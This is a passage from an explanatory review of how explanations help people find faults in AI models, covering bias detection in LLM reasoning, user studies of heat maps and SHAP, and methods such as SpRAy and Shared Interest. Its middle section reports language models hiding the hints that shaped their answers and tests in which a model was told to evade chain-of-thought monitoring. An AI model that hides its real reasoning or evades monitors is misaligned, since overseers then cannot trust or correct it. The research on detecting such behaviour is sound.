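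Nothing distinguishes those 4 from the other 50. They probably have a steady income or a small debt too, and the model can cite these facts truthfully. Someone debugging the model who reads all 54 explanations will find a plausible reason for approval in each. The model approves applicants with the sentence only 8% more often than those without it, so a single approval is almost no evidence that the sentence had an effect.

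Running the model on both versions of one application does not show whether the sentence affects its decisions, because language models usually pick words partly at random. The same application may succeed on one run and fail on the next. In the extreme case, every decision is an independent draw. If the approval rate is 54% with the sentence and 50% without it, then among 100 pairs the model would approve only the version with the sentence in about 27 (0.54 × 0.50) and only the version without it in about 23 (0.46 × 0.50). In nearly half of the pairs with different decisions, the sentence would seem to hurt the application, although it raises the approval rate overall.

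McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, compares these two numbers, b and c:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

With counts of 27 and 23, the test statistic is 16/50 = 0.32, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. With 2,500 pairs, the expected counts are 675 and 575 and the statistic is 8.0, so the effect is clear, even though the individual transcripts look the same as before. Far fewer pairs would be enough for a perfectly consistent model, because all of its flips would be in the same direction.

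Bias might even operate through the written reasoning itself. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes a chain of thought as a series of choices about what to consider next. Hidden information can nudge these choices while the text remains plausible. A model might mention an applicant's debt slightly more often, or call the same debt "manageable" slightly less often. Each sentence could be defensible, so a reader checking the logic would find no gap.

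### Searching for biases that the reasoning omits

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such biases. The method needs only a model's decisions and written reasoning.

1. **Propose candidate properties.** The researchers sort the applications into ten clusters of similar texts and take three from each. A language model suggests properties that might influence a decision. It sees the applications but not the decisions of the model under test.
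2. **Remove openly stated reasons.** They run the model under test on unaltered applications and drop any property that it cites as a reason in more than 30 per cent of its responses.
3. **Create pairs.** For each remaining property, a language model writes two versions of an application, one with the property and one without it. Another check discards properties whose versions also differ in other ways. It removed 42 per cent of the candidates.
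4. **Test the difference.** They count how often the decision flips in each direction and apply McNemar's test, starting with 20 applications per cluster and doubling the number at each stage. They stop early if the evidence is already very strong or if a property has almost no chance of reaching significance.
5. **Check the reasoning.** For pairs with different decisions, a language model judges whether the reasoning cites the property. The method reports a property as an unstated bias only if at most 30 per cent of these cases cite it.

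Testing many properties produces false discoveries by chance, so the researchers divide the 5 per cent significance level by the number of properties tested. This makes small effects harder to establish. The value of 8.0 in the loan example corresponds to a probability of about 0.005. That would be significant if only one property were tested, but not if 20 were, because the threshold would then be 0.0025.

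The study covered seven models and three tasks, using 1,336 pairings of a CV with a job description, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The unstated biases shifted acceptance rates by about 1.5 to 6 percentage points. In hiring, five models favoured women. The method also found biases that earlier manual studies of these tasks had not covered. For instance, two Gemma models approved more loans when the application had a formal tone, and QwQ-32B preferred candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not ask for it.

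On the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 points more often. In one pair, it treated a debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version but decided that good credit outweighed the same ratio in the other. It cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the flipped cases. "Unstated" here therefore means "rarely stated", and someone who read a few dozen flipped cases might well find one that mentions religion, but they would need the pairs to know which cases had flipped.

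Arcuschin and colleagues tested the method on known biases by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise certain properties, either secretly or openly. The method found 34 of the 40 secret biases and, for each of those 34, correctly identified whether the model favoured or penalised the property. It also correctly left out all 40 biases that the model stated openly.

The method can find only biases that the proposing model suggests. It also counts a denial as a mention. Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning often mentioned an applicant's background and dismissed it, in one case as irrelevant to a loan. If the background still affected the decision, the method would filter out the bias even though the stated reasoning was false. The model may therefore have biases that the method does not report. Some reported properties may also be legitimate criteria that the model's reasoning left out.

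### Tasks that require written reasoning

The case for trusting a model's stated reasoning is strongest when the model cannot reach the answer without it. A model has to work through a complicated calculation in writing, but it can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without mentioning it, because it can process the hint in a single forward pass (the computation that produces one word).

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. METR chose maths problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten and added clues to the answers, so a correct answer showed that the model had used the clue. Some clues required work, such as solving a puzzle in an email. In 21,272 runs with clues that the model could not decode without written reasoning, METR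 found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue.

This is a looser standard than the one in the hint experiments. A model passes if it works through the puzzle in the text, even if it claims to have seen the numbers in a dream. When METR required an explicit mention of the clue, models did not reliably provide one, even with complex clues. But the looser standard is often enough for someone debugging a model, because the calculation shows that the model used the clue. A language model that saw only the problem and the response detected 99.3 per cent of the cases where a model had used a clue, and correctly identified 96.2 per cent of the cases where it had not. METR's prompts strongly encouraged models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often than usual.

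The pattern mostly holds for newer models. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on science questions with simple or complex hints. With simple hints, all eleven chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint more often than chance would explain. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the excess fell close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but almost always said so. The experiment cannot show whether the other models failed to decode the complex hints or became less willing to follow them once they had to write out the steps.

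Which tasks require written reasoning depends on the model. Dhoot and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 decoded hints based on multi-digit multiplication 44 to 56 points more accurately with written reasoning, while Claude Opus 4.8 gained at most 12 points. A more capable model may therefore be able to do silently what an older one had to write down. So far, models often write their reasoning down anyway. In tests with five kinds of complex hint, the rate at which models used a hint without mentioning it never exceeded 30 per cent, even where a model could have decoded the hint silently. Dhoot and colleagues warn that models could stop writing this reasoning down if developers trained them against a system that monitors it.

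The latest models call for more caution. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. The replication on thirty models also found that many recent ones, including GPT-5.6, show outsiders only a summary of their reasoning. The GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them in those summaries.

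Even when a task requires written reasoning, the text may not include everything that influenced the answer. For example, a model may need to write several paragraphs to compare a candidate's experience with a long list of job requirements, but it can be influenced by the name at the top of the CV without writing anything about it.

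## What people conclude from explanations

If a language model's stated reasons never mention the name on a CV, even a careful reader will not learn from them that the name affected the output. When an explanation does contain evidence of a fault, a person still has to notice it and then make the right decision about the model. Many studies measure only one of these steps.

In the hospital's case, there is evidence if explanations of the network that relies on the tag differ from those of a sound network. The engineer may still not notice, because she takes the bright corner for noise or thinks up a harmless reason for it. If she does notice, she may approve the network anyway because its test accuracy is high. Or she may crop out the tags and leave the network relying on something else that distinguishes the same X-rays. Roughly,

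P(an explanation leads to the right decision) = P(evidence) × P(noticing, given evidence) × P(right decision, given noticing)

If each factor is 0.7, the product is about 0.34. A perfect explanation method would raise it only to 0.49.

People can also reach the right decision without using the explanation. Most participants in the 2020 dog-breed study did so by judging from the predictions. To isolate the effect of explanations, an experiment needs a comparison group that sees only the predictions.

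### Noticing a fault that is on the screen

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, asked six data scientists at a large technology company what commonly goes wrong in their work. They then built these problems into the Adult income data and gave the data and a trained model to eleven people with machine-learning experience. Five used SHAP. The other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, so a person can look at each curve separately. Both tools offered local explanations as well as summaries of the whole model.

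| Problem | Participants who identified it |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Two features with the same information | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bins | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994, possibly out of date | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples (20 errors) to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

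On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems, although the researchers gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests. General experience was probably enough to identify the two problems that most people found. Participants had to find the other four in the data or the plots, and they succeeded in only 11 of a possible 44 cases.

The age problem shows how someone can see the evidence of a fault and still miss it. The researchers set the age to 38 for 10 per cent of the people with high incomes, so the predictions jumped at 38. One participant saw the jump and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared the averages in the data with the SHAP plot, found that they agreed, and reported complete confidence. But the fault was in the data, so a correct explanation of the model was bound to agree with the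 data.

Participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. In a later survey, Kaur and colleagues asked 197 people with machine-learning experience what the plots' axes meant. Only 5.6 per cent accurately described the score in a local explanation, and 54.6 per cent did not understand it at all.

Showing people more of a model does not necessarily help. Kaur and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied the number of features in a model and whether people could see its inner workings. People found it easier to predict what a model with few features would do, but neither change affected how willing they were to follow its predictions. Too much transparency could even overload people with information and lead them to follow a model when it made a mistake.

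### Finding bugs, and finding the wrong ones

The most encouraging results come from Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*. They asked 18 machine-learning practitioners to take over a bird classifier that an intern had supposedly left behind. The researchers had planted several bugs in it. For example, every training photograph of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no other training photograph did. Participants had heat maps, written descriptions of what the maps highlighted, summaries for each species, a search function, and a page on how experts recognise each bird.

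In one-hour sessions, participants found 3.5 bugs on average, and some experienced participants found seven. A bug counted as one if the participant also proposed a suitable remedy, and as half if not. Five participants suggested adding classes, for instance by separating male pine grosbeaks, which are red, from the yellow females that the network confused with goldfinches.

The average may overstate what people would find alone, because the researchers discussed four specific failures with participants after letting them explore freely. Participants usually started from wrong predictions. Unless something prompted them, they rarely considered that a correct prediction might rest on the wrong feature, as with the hospital's tag. Some found this kind of fault by accident while investigating an error.

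Explanations also led some participants to wrong or vague conclusions. After looking at a few images, one participant decided that the network relied on colour for most species, then looked at other species to confirm this, without working out which colours caused problems for which birds or searching for other bugs. Balayn and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Other participants inferred a faulty feature from very few heat maps and proposed a fix for a bug the network did not have.

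A subtler mistake was to assume that the network had used the right features whenever its prediction was right. By this reasoning, a cactus in a correctly classified woodpecker photograph would count as a good feature. People who made this mistake also dismissed the features behind wrong predictions as irrelevant, though some were relevant.

A highlighted wing could mean that the network uses the wing's colour or its shape, so a better way to check a hunch is to look for cases that could prove it wrong. If the network relies on cacti to recognise woodpeckers, it should do worse on images of woodpeckers without a cactus. Participants could use the search function for checks like this, but only half used it. Only two asked how the heat maps were computed, and nobody considered that some highlighted pixels might be noise.

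The study had no control group, so it cannot show how many bugs people would have found from the photographs and predictions alone. Balayn and colleagues point out that most people they had interviewed earlier, who had few or no explanations, skipped checking their hypotheses. But those people were describing what they would do with a hypothetical model, so the comparison is weak.

### Whether to trust the model

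In their survey, Kaur and colleagues also used the same faulty income data to test whether people would react to nonsensical explanations. About half the participants saw the real explanations, and the rest saw versions with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important.

People who saw the rearranged names were less confident that the model was reasonable. But few participants in any group said they were suspicious, and the groups did not differ in how ready they thought the model was for deployment. Overall, about two-thirds leaned towards deployment, many of them citing intuition or the performance figures, while 14.2 per cent were neutral and 18.3 per cent rated the model as not ready. More experienced participants gave somewhat lower ratings. Since everyone saw some kind of explanation, the survey cannot show whether people would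 have been more cautious without one.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see an AI model's predictions either with heat maps (226 clinicians) or alone (231). The clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, according to The Hospitalist, and assessed whether the patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

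Some predictions came from reasonably accurate models, and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. The table shows how the predictions changed the clinicians' accuracy, which was about 73 per cent without AI.

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
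| Biased | −11.3 points | about −9 points |

Most of these figures come from Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, which the researchers' university published. The last comes from AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps lost about two points less than those who didn't, but they still did much worse than without AI. Jabbour and colleagues concluded that the explanations did not mitigate the harm.

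The experiment measured diagnoses, so it does not show at what point the explanations failed. The heat maps may have been unclear. Malcom and Smith say that they highlighted irrelevant information such as low bone density in patients over 80, but a heat map only marks a region and cannot show which property of that region mattered, such as density. Many clinicians may not have been looking for a fault, since Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67 per cent did not know that models could be systematically biased. Clinicians who did find a heat map odd might still have followed the prediction, because the cases were hard and nobody told them the right answer.

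Experts are also reluctant to overrule a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The experiment did not test explanations, but a person who notices something odd in an explanation has to overcome the same reluctance.

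Explanations may increase people's trust in an AI system. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports this effect among clinicians. In the same study, advice from an AI system raised clinicians' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on the two classes) from 66.2 to 72.3 per cent, but adding explanations made no significant further difference. Greater trust becomes a problem if the system has a fault that nobody has found, though it does no harm if the system is usually right.

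### Removing what looks wrong

Someone who correctly identifies a spurious cue can still choose the wrong remedy. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) studied image models that score a set of understandable concepts, such as "hooked beak" or "beach", and then calculate the answer from those scores. A person can delete any concept that looks spurious.

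Six computer-science graduate students each did this for two kinds of model and two tasks, telling waterbirds from landbirds and cats from dogs. PIP-Net presents its concepts as image patches, and Post-hoc CBM presents them as words. The instructions told the students about the wolf and the snow and asked them to mark similar concepts. The table shows accuracy on the worst subgroup, for example waterbirds photographed on land.

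| Model and task | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, then retrained with CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, birds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, cats and dogs | 52.4% | 55.0% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, birds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, cats and dogs | 84.5% | 73.9% | 89.3% |

Removing the marked concepts helped PIP-Net slightly but made Post-hoc CBM worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect this is because Post-hoc CBM used only about 10 to 30 concepts and had relied on background concepts at the expense of useful ones. When they retrained it in the ordinary way, it replaced the deleted concepts with new background ones such as "water" and "bamboo". Their method, CBDebug, gives more weight to training images that contradict the spurious pattern, such as a waterbird on grass. It also adds the unwanted concepts to images that fit the pattern, so that those concepts no longer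 predict the answer.

The size of the 13.9 per cent loss for Post-hoc CBM is uncertain because the results varied a lot between sessions, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points. But the risk is plausible, and it also applies to the engineer. If she covers the tags without retraining the network properly, she may end up with a worse network.

The students also disagreed about what to remove, especially when reviewing Post-hoc CBM. Pairs who reviewed the same Post-hoc CBM model agreed only 51.4 per cent of the time on birds and 44.8 per cent on cats and dogs, compared with 97.9 and 82.4 per cent for PIP-Net. A picture of bamboo may be easier to judge than a word such as "striped", which could describe either a bird or its surroundings.

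This experiment provides more evidence about repairing faults than about discovering them, because the students knew what kind of fault to look for. They reviewed a list of the model's concepts rather than explanations of single predictions, and no group worked without explanations.

### What the successes have in common

People have found faults most reliably when they already had some idea of what to look for, as Enouen and Galhotra's students did. In the 2022 study of 200 people, only one group conclusively rejected the faulty model, and it was one of the groups that had been warned.

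It also helps if the cue is easy to see and name, like snow, a cactus or the word "Posting". *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives an example of a cue that nobody planted. Deasy and colleagues had built a model to predict deaths in intensive care from a large set of patient data, without first selecting the variables. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. The feature had a readable name, and anyone who knows why priests visit hospitals can see the problem. The prediction may be accurate for now but could go wrong if the pattern of visits changes.

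People need to know the subject to recognise less obvious cues. In Balayn and colleagues' study, all but one participant used the information about how experts recognise birds, but not consistently. Two correctly worked out how two similar woodpeckers differ, but did not look up the pine grosbeak and so missed the difference between its males and females.

Being free to probe a model also helped participants in the same study. They compared correct and incorrect predictions side by side, and some ran two searches that differed in a single feature to see how much it mattered. Those with computer-vision experience generally found more bugs, while some without it did not know where to start.

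These conditions often occurred together, and few of the experiments varied them separately, so their individual effects are uncertain. Some of them hold for the engineer at the hospital. A printed tag is easy to see, and she can test the network on altered X-rays. But nobody has warned her about tags, and she may not know which parts of a knee matter for arthritis.

### Planted bugs and unfamiliar models

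Most of these experiments used planted bugs, because researchers need to know what participants should find. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) argues that such tests can make explanations look more useful than they are. One reason is that some planted cues are unnatural. In an earlier test with film reviews, researchers inserted "text" into every positive sentence and "video" into every negative one. This made the sentences ungrammatical, so a reader could spot the cue without any explanation.

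The other reason is that researchers often show participants only examples that contain the bug. To create a more natural bug, Idahl and colleagues deleted all the negative reviews that contained the word "movie". The model then learned to treat the word as a sign of praise, and its accuracy on test reviews containing it fell to 47.5 per cent, about chance. The bug was easy to notice in explanations of those reviews. But the word appeared in fewer than 3.3 per cent of the reviews, and in practice nobody can select the revealing ones in advance, so someone who explained a random review would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

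Other features of these experiments may make people look less capable than they are. Participants usually spent an hour or less on a model someone else had built, and they had little at stake. A model's owner knows where the data came from, can ask the people who collected it, and can return to a suspicion the next day. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that longer studies might reveal different behaviour. But an owner who has spent months on a model may also be more inclined to explain away a strange plot.

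Real discoveries such as the priest's visit avoid these problems, but they do not show how often explanations work, because people report the faults they find and nobody can count the ones they missed.

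## Combining local explanations into a global picture

A person can read a few dozen explanations in an hour and may miss the ones that reveal a fault. A computer can explain every input in a dataset, so a fault no longer goes unnoticed just because nobody checked the right input. It is then difficult to condense thousands of explanations into a summary that a person can understand and that still shows the fault.

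Explaining every input used to take a lot of computing time. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) introduced a fast algorithm for calculating exact Shapley values for models built from decision trees, such as XGBoost. They estimated that general-purpose methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain their kidney-disease dataset of 10,745 clinic visits, and more than three years to score pairs of features as well.

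### What an average hides

The usual summary takes a feature's score on each of n inputs, drops the sign and averages:

importance of feature j = (1/n) Σᵢ |φⱼ(xᵢ)|

SHAP's software draws the result as a bar chart. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten developers who had experience with explanation tools, and all ten used such rankings somewhere in their work.

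Suppose a model's output is f = x₁x₂, where each feature is independently −1 or +1 with equal probability. The expected output is zero when only one feature is known, so in each order SHAP credits the whole output to the feature it reveals last. Since x₁ comes last in one of the two orders, its score is x₁x₂/2, which is +0.5 on half of the inputs and −0.5 on the other half. These scores average to 0, as if x₁ had no effect. Their absolute values average to 0.5, which gives the right size but hides that raising x₁ raises the output when x₂ is +1 and lowers it when x₂ is −1. A bar chart of average absolute scores would look the same for the model (x₁ + x₂)/2, in which raising x₁ always raises the output. If x₁ were part-time work and x₂ the applicant's sex, the chart would not show that the first model counted part-time work in favour of one sex and against the other.

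A scatter plot solves this problem by showing each input as a dot, with the feature's value on one axis and its score on the other. For x₁x₂, the dots at each value of x₁ split into two groups. Lundberg and colleagues saw a milder version of this split in a mortality model, where a blood pressure of 180 affected the predicted risk differently depending on the person's age.

Averages also dilute rare cues. Suppose a tag has a score of 0.9 on the 1 per cent of inputs that carry it and 0 elsewhere, while a harmless feature has a score of 0.05 on half the inputs and -0.05 on the other half. Ignoring sign, the tag's average score is 0.009, less than a fifth of the harmless feature's. Okeson and colleagues suggest ranking features by other statistics too, and the table shows two of these for the example.

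| Summary of the scores | Rare tag | Harmless feature |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute score | 0.009 | 0.05 |
| Range (highest minus lowest) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Typical range (95th minus 5th percentile) | 0 | 0.1 |

The remaining statistic is the share of inputs for which a feature is among the three most important, and the tag could reach at most 1 per cent. Only the range puts the tag first, but a single odd input can also produce a large range, so a list sorted by range will contain many false alarms.

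The rankings also differed on real data. In a model of the Adult income data, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute score but second by range, because a few people had unusually high losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean (0.73) but was among the top three features for only 20 per cent of people, compared with 34 per cent for weekly working hours, which had a lower mean (0.43).

Okeson and colleagues then gave seven of the ten developers the standard ranking, followed by all four rankings together. Five said they would investigate the features on which the rankings disagreed. One found a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which probably meant a missing or mistyped value. Participants became less sure that they understood the model, as the researchers had hoped, but they worried about how long it took to compare the rankings. The study had no planted bugs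 and everyone saw the standard ranking first, so it does not measure how many more faults people would find with all four rankings. Both versions also included plots of every individual score, so the information was already on the screen, but people noticed it only when they saw it in a shorter summary.

### When a score of zero means something

Developers also use average feature scores to decide which features to drop from a model. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can fail even if a feature's score is exactly zero on every possible data point. In their example, the features are two coordinates, and all the data lies on a ring in the plane. SHAP combines the first coordinate of one point with the second coordinate of another, and many of these combinations fall off the ring. The researchers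 chose the model's outputs off the ring so that the first coordinate scores zero everywhere on the ring, although the outputs there clearly depend on it.

Their simple remedy for a table is to shuffle each column separately before calculating and averaging the SHAP scores. The explained points then include the unnatural combinations of values, so the model's dependence on a feature can no longer go undetected. If a feature's SHAP value is zero for every such combination, the model provably does not depend on the feature anywhere among them. This is a stronger guarantee than any single explanation can give, since the impossibility theorem for SHAP concerns scores at one input. They prove a similar result for small average scores, and for KernelSHAP, the most widely used approximation.

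A feature with a small average effect can still have a large effect on a few inputs, so the guarantee does not rule out the rare tag, whose average effect is 0.009. The method also suits tables much better than images, because shuffling the columns of an image dataset would mix pixels from different X-rays into noise.

### Choosing examples that differ

LIME's answer to the same problem is to pick a few predictions for a person to read. In the submodular pick, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced together with LIME, software explains every input and adds up each feature's absolute scores to get its total importance. The user sets a budget, for example ten examples. The software then looks for the set V of that size with the highest value of

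Σⱼ Iⱼ × [1 if feature j appears in the explanation of some example in V, otherwise 0]

where Iⱼ is the total importance of feature j. It does this greedily, by repeatedly adding the example that raises the sum most. A feature counts only once, so a second example with the same words adds nothing. If "Posting" has a total importance of 50, "Host" 30 and "God" 20, a post explained by the first two contributes 80. After that, a post explained by "God" alone contributes 20, while another "Posting" and "Host" post contributes nothing.

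The submodular pick reduces repetition, which wastes much of a debugger's time when the examples are random. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that 75 per cent of people picked the better of two classifiers from explanations of random examples, and that more did so with the submodular pick. The survey also notes that the method needs a LIME explanation for every input, which can take a lot of computation.

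The rule against repetition helps a rare cue, but the cue still has a low total. Ten explanations of ten words each cover at most 100 words, so they may miss the cue in a vocabulary of thousands. Ribeiro and colleagues left the pick step for images to future work. The patches that LIME cuts from one photograph have no obvious counterparts in another, whereas words recur across texts.

### Clustering heat maps

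Averaging heat maps does not work well for images. A network may recognise some ships by their sails and others by the bow or the wheelhouse, and the average map then highlights little more than the centre of the picture. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) group similar maps instead. Their paper, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions. Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), has four steps.

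1. **Explain the images.** Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the class score and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each layer in proportion to what each unit contributed. The pixel scores add up to the class score.
2. **Shrink the maps** to one small common size.
3. **Cluster them.** The software calculates how similar each pair of maps is, for instance as exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²/2σ²) for maps hᵢ and hⱼ. It treats the maps as a network with these similarities as links, and looks for groups with strong links inside and weak ones between them.
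4. **Choose which classes to inspect.** If the maps form k well-separated groups, the k smallest eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links are near zero and the next one is clearly larger. A large jump suggests that the model uses several distinct strategies.

About a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 images, had a source tag in a corner, which nobody had noticed when the collection came into use. SpRAy separated four strategies that a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image model, used to recognise horses in these photographs: the horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright photographs, and the tag in wide ones. Counterfactual tests confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag. Cutting it out greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and adding one to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from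 "car" to "horse".

The researchers already knew about the tag from reading individual heat maps, so a second result is better evidence that clustering helps. They had inspected a neural network's heat maps by hand for all 20 classes and noticed nothing wrong with the aeroplane maps. SpRAy showed that the network used several distinct strategies for aeroplanes, one of which relied on the image border. The network needed square images, so the software had padded the photographs, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

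Clustering makes it much less likely that a common cue goes unnoticed because the person debugging the model opened the wrong examples. It also helps with correct predictions, which people rarely question, since two correctly classified photographs of horses can end up in different clusters. But the tag took up two clusters because its position depended on the shape of the photograph. A cue that appears in many different places might be spread over so many clusters that none stands out.

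Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy for labelling which images contain a cue. They found that it struggled with complex features and with severe imbalance between groups. However, they knew of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling by hand. If 1 per cent of 5,000 X-rays carried a tag, only 50 maps would be unusual, which may be too few to form a clear cluster.

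SpRAy can partly overcome the problem of cues that share a location. Delzer and Bender note that it can cluster attributions from a deeper layer, where texture and colour may activate different units even if they cover the same pixels. They also show a simple case with handwritten zeros, half red and half white. The maps formed two clusters, one for recognition by colour and one for recognition by shape. A person still has to interpret each cluster.

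### Comparing heat maps with human annotations

If people have marked the part of each image that matters, software can find suspicious explanations without clustering them. In Boggust, Hoover and colleagues' (2022) *Shared Interest*, G is the set of pixels or words that a person marked and S is the set that the attribution method considers important. Three numbers describe how they overlap:

- similarity = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|
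- ground truth coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|
- saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|

Suppose a radiologist marks 2,000 pixels around a knee joint. The heat map highlights 1,000 pixels, of which 200 are inside the marked region and 800 are on the hospital's tag. The similarity is 200/2,800, or about 0.07, the ground truth coverage is 0.1 and the saliency coverage is 0.2. The engineer could sort thousands of correctly classified X-rays by saliency coverage and start with the lowest. A tagged X-ray would then come near the top of her list even if tags were rare and nobody had suspected them.

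Boggust and colleagues combine the three numbers with whether the prediction was right, and describe eight recurring patterns. In one, called "distractor", the model is wrong and relies on the surroundings, as when snow leads it to predict an arctic fox. They also found correct predictions in ImageNet that relied on context, as when the model recognised an electric locomotive by the tracks. They tried the method with a dermatologist and a machine-learning researcher, who found reasons to doubt a model and problems that earlier manual analysis had missed. These were case studies, so they do not show how often the method would succeed.

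The measures depend on the quality of the annotations and the heat maps. Someone has to mark every image, and the user has to choose a cut-off that turns continuous scores into a set S. Boggust and colleagues used the five most supportive patches for LIME and everything scoring more than one standard deviation above the mean for gradients. The measures also can't show which cue the network uses inside the marked area, so the overlap can be perfect even if the network relies on the blur of the joint rather than its shape.

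### Explaining the loss over time

A model can also develop faults after deployment, when the data changes. Lundberg and colleagues looked for such faults by explaining the model's loss instead of its prediction and plotting every feature's score over time. A positive score means the feature increased the error, and a negative score means the feature reduced it.

Lundberg et al. (2020) used records of 147,000 hospital procedures, with 2,185 features, to predict how long each procedure would take. They trained the model on the first year of data and simulated its use over the next three. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13, a typical mistake in a data pipeline. The model's overall loss did not reveal the swap, but a plot of the room 6 feature's contribution to the loss clearly showed when it began.

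Two other plots revealed problems that nobody had planted. The score for general anaesthesia rose sharply for a short period early in the deployment because a temporary configuration fault in the hospital's electronic records had affected some of the procedures. The score for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, rose gradually. Information about the disorder reduced the model's error at first but eventually increased it, because new technology and staffing changed how long the relevant procedures took.

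These two discoveries are stronger evidence than the swapped rooms, because in that test the researchers knew which of 2,185 plots to look at. A hospital would need an automatic alarm for each feature, and with so many features, some alarms would go off by chance. It would also need the true outcomes. The length of an operation is known the same day, but the correct arthritis grade may require a second opinion or never be known.

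The method also may not expose a spurious cue that has been present since training. As long as the tag occurs together with arthritis, it reduces the network's loss and looks like a useful feature. It would look harmful only once the data included X-rays from another clinic where the two didn't occur together. Likewise, a gap between groups of patients stays hidden until someone compares the scores by group.

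### Rules that imitate the model

Another approach summarises the whole model directly, without using individual explanations. A rule-based surrogate is a short list of rules, or a small decision tree, that a developer trains to reproduce the model's outputs rather than the true labels. Its fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the model agree. Some researchers show such rules to a supervisor while the model is still training.

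Rules can describe combinations of features that single scores don't show. Two rules are enough to describe x₁x₂: "if the features are equal, answer +1" and "if they differ, answer −1". Together they cover every input, so the reader does not have to guess where an explanation applies. But fidelity is an average too. If 1 per cent of patients have a tag and the network always answers "arthritis" for them, a rule list that never mentions tags can reach a fidelity of 99 per cent. The developer could add rules until the tag appears, but the list would soon be too long to read.

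### Asthma and pneumonia

An additive model avoids imitation because its summary is the model itself. It adds up one curve per feature and, in the version that Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used, some terms for pairs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where g converts the expected outcome to a scale on which the terms add up. A person can look at each fⱼ as a graph and each pair term as a coloured grid. The change of direction in x₁x₂ would be visible in such a grid.

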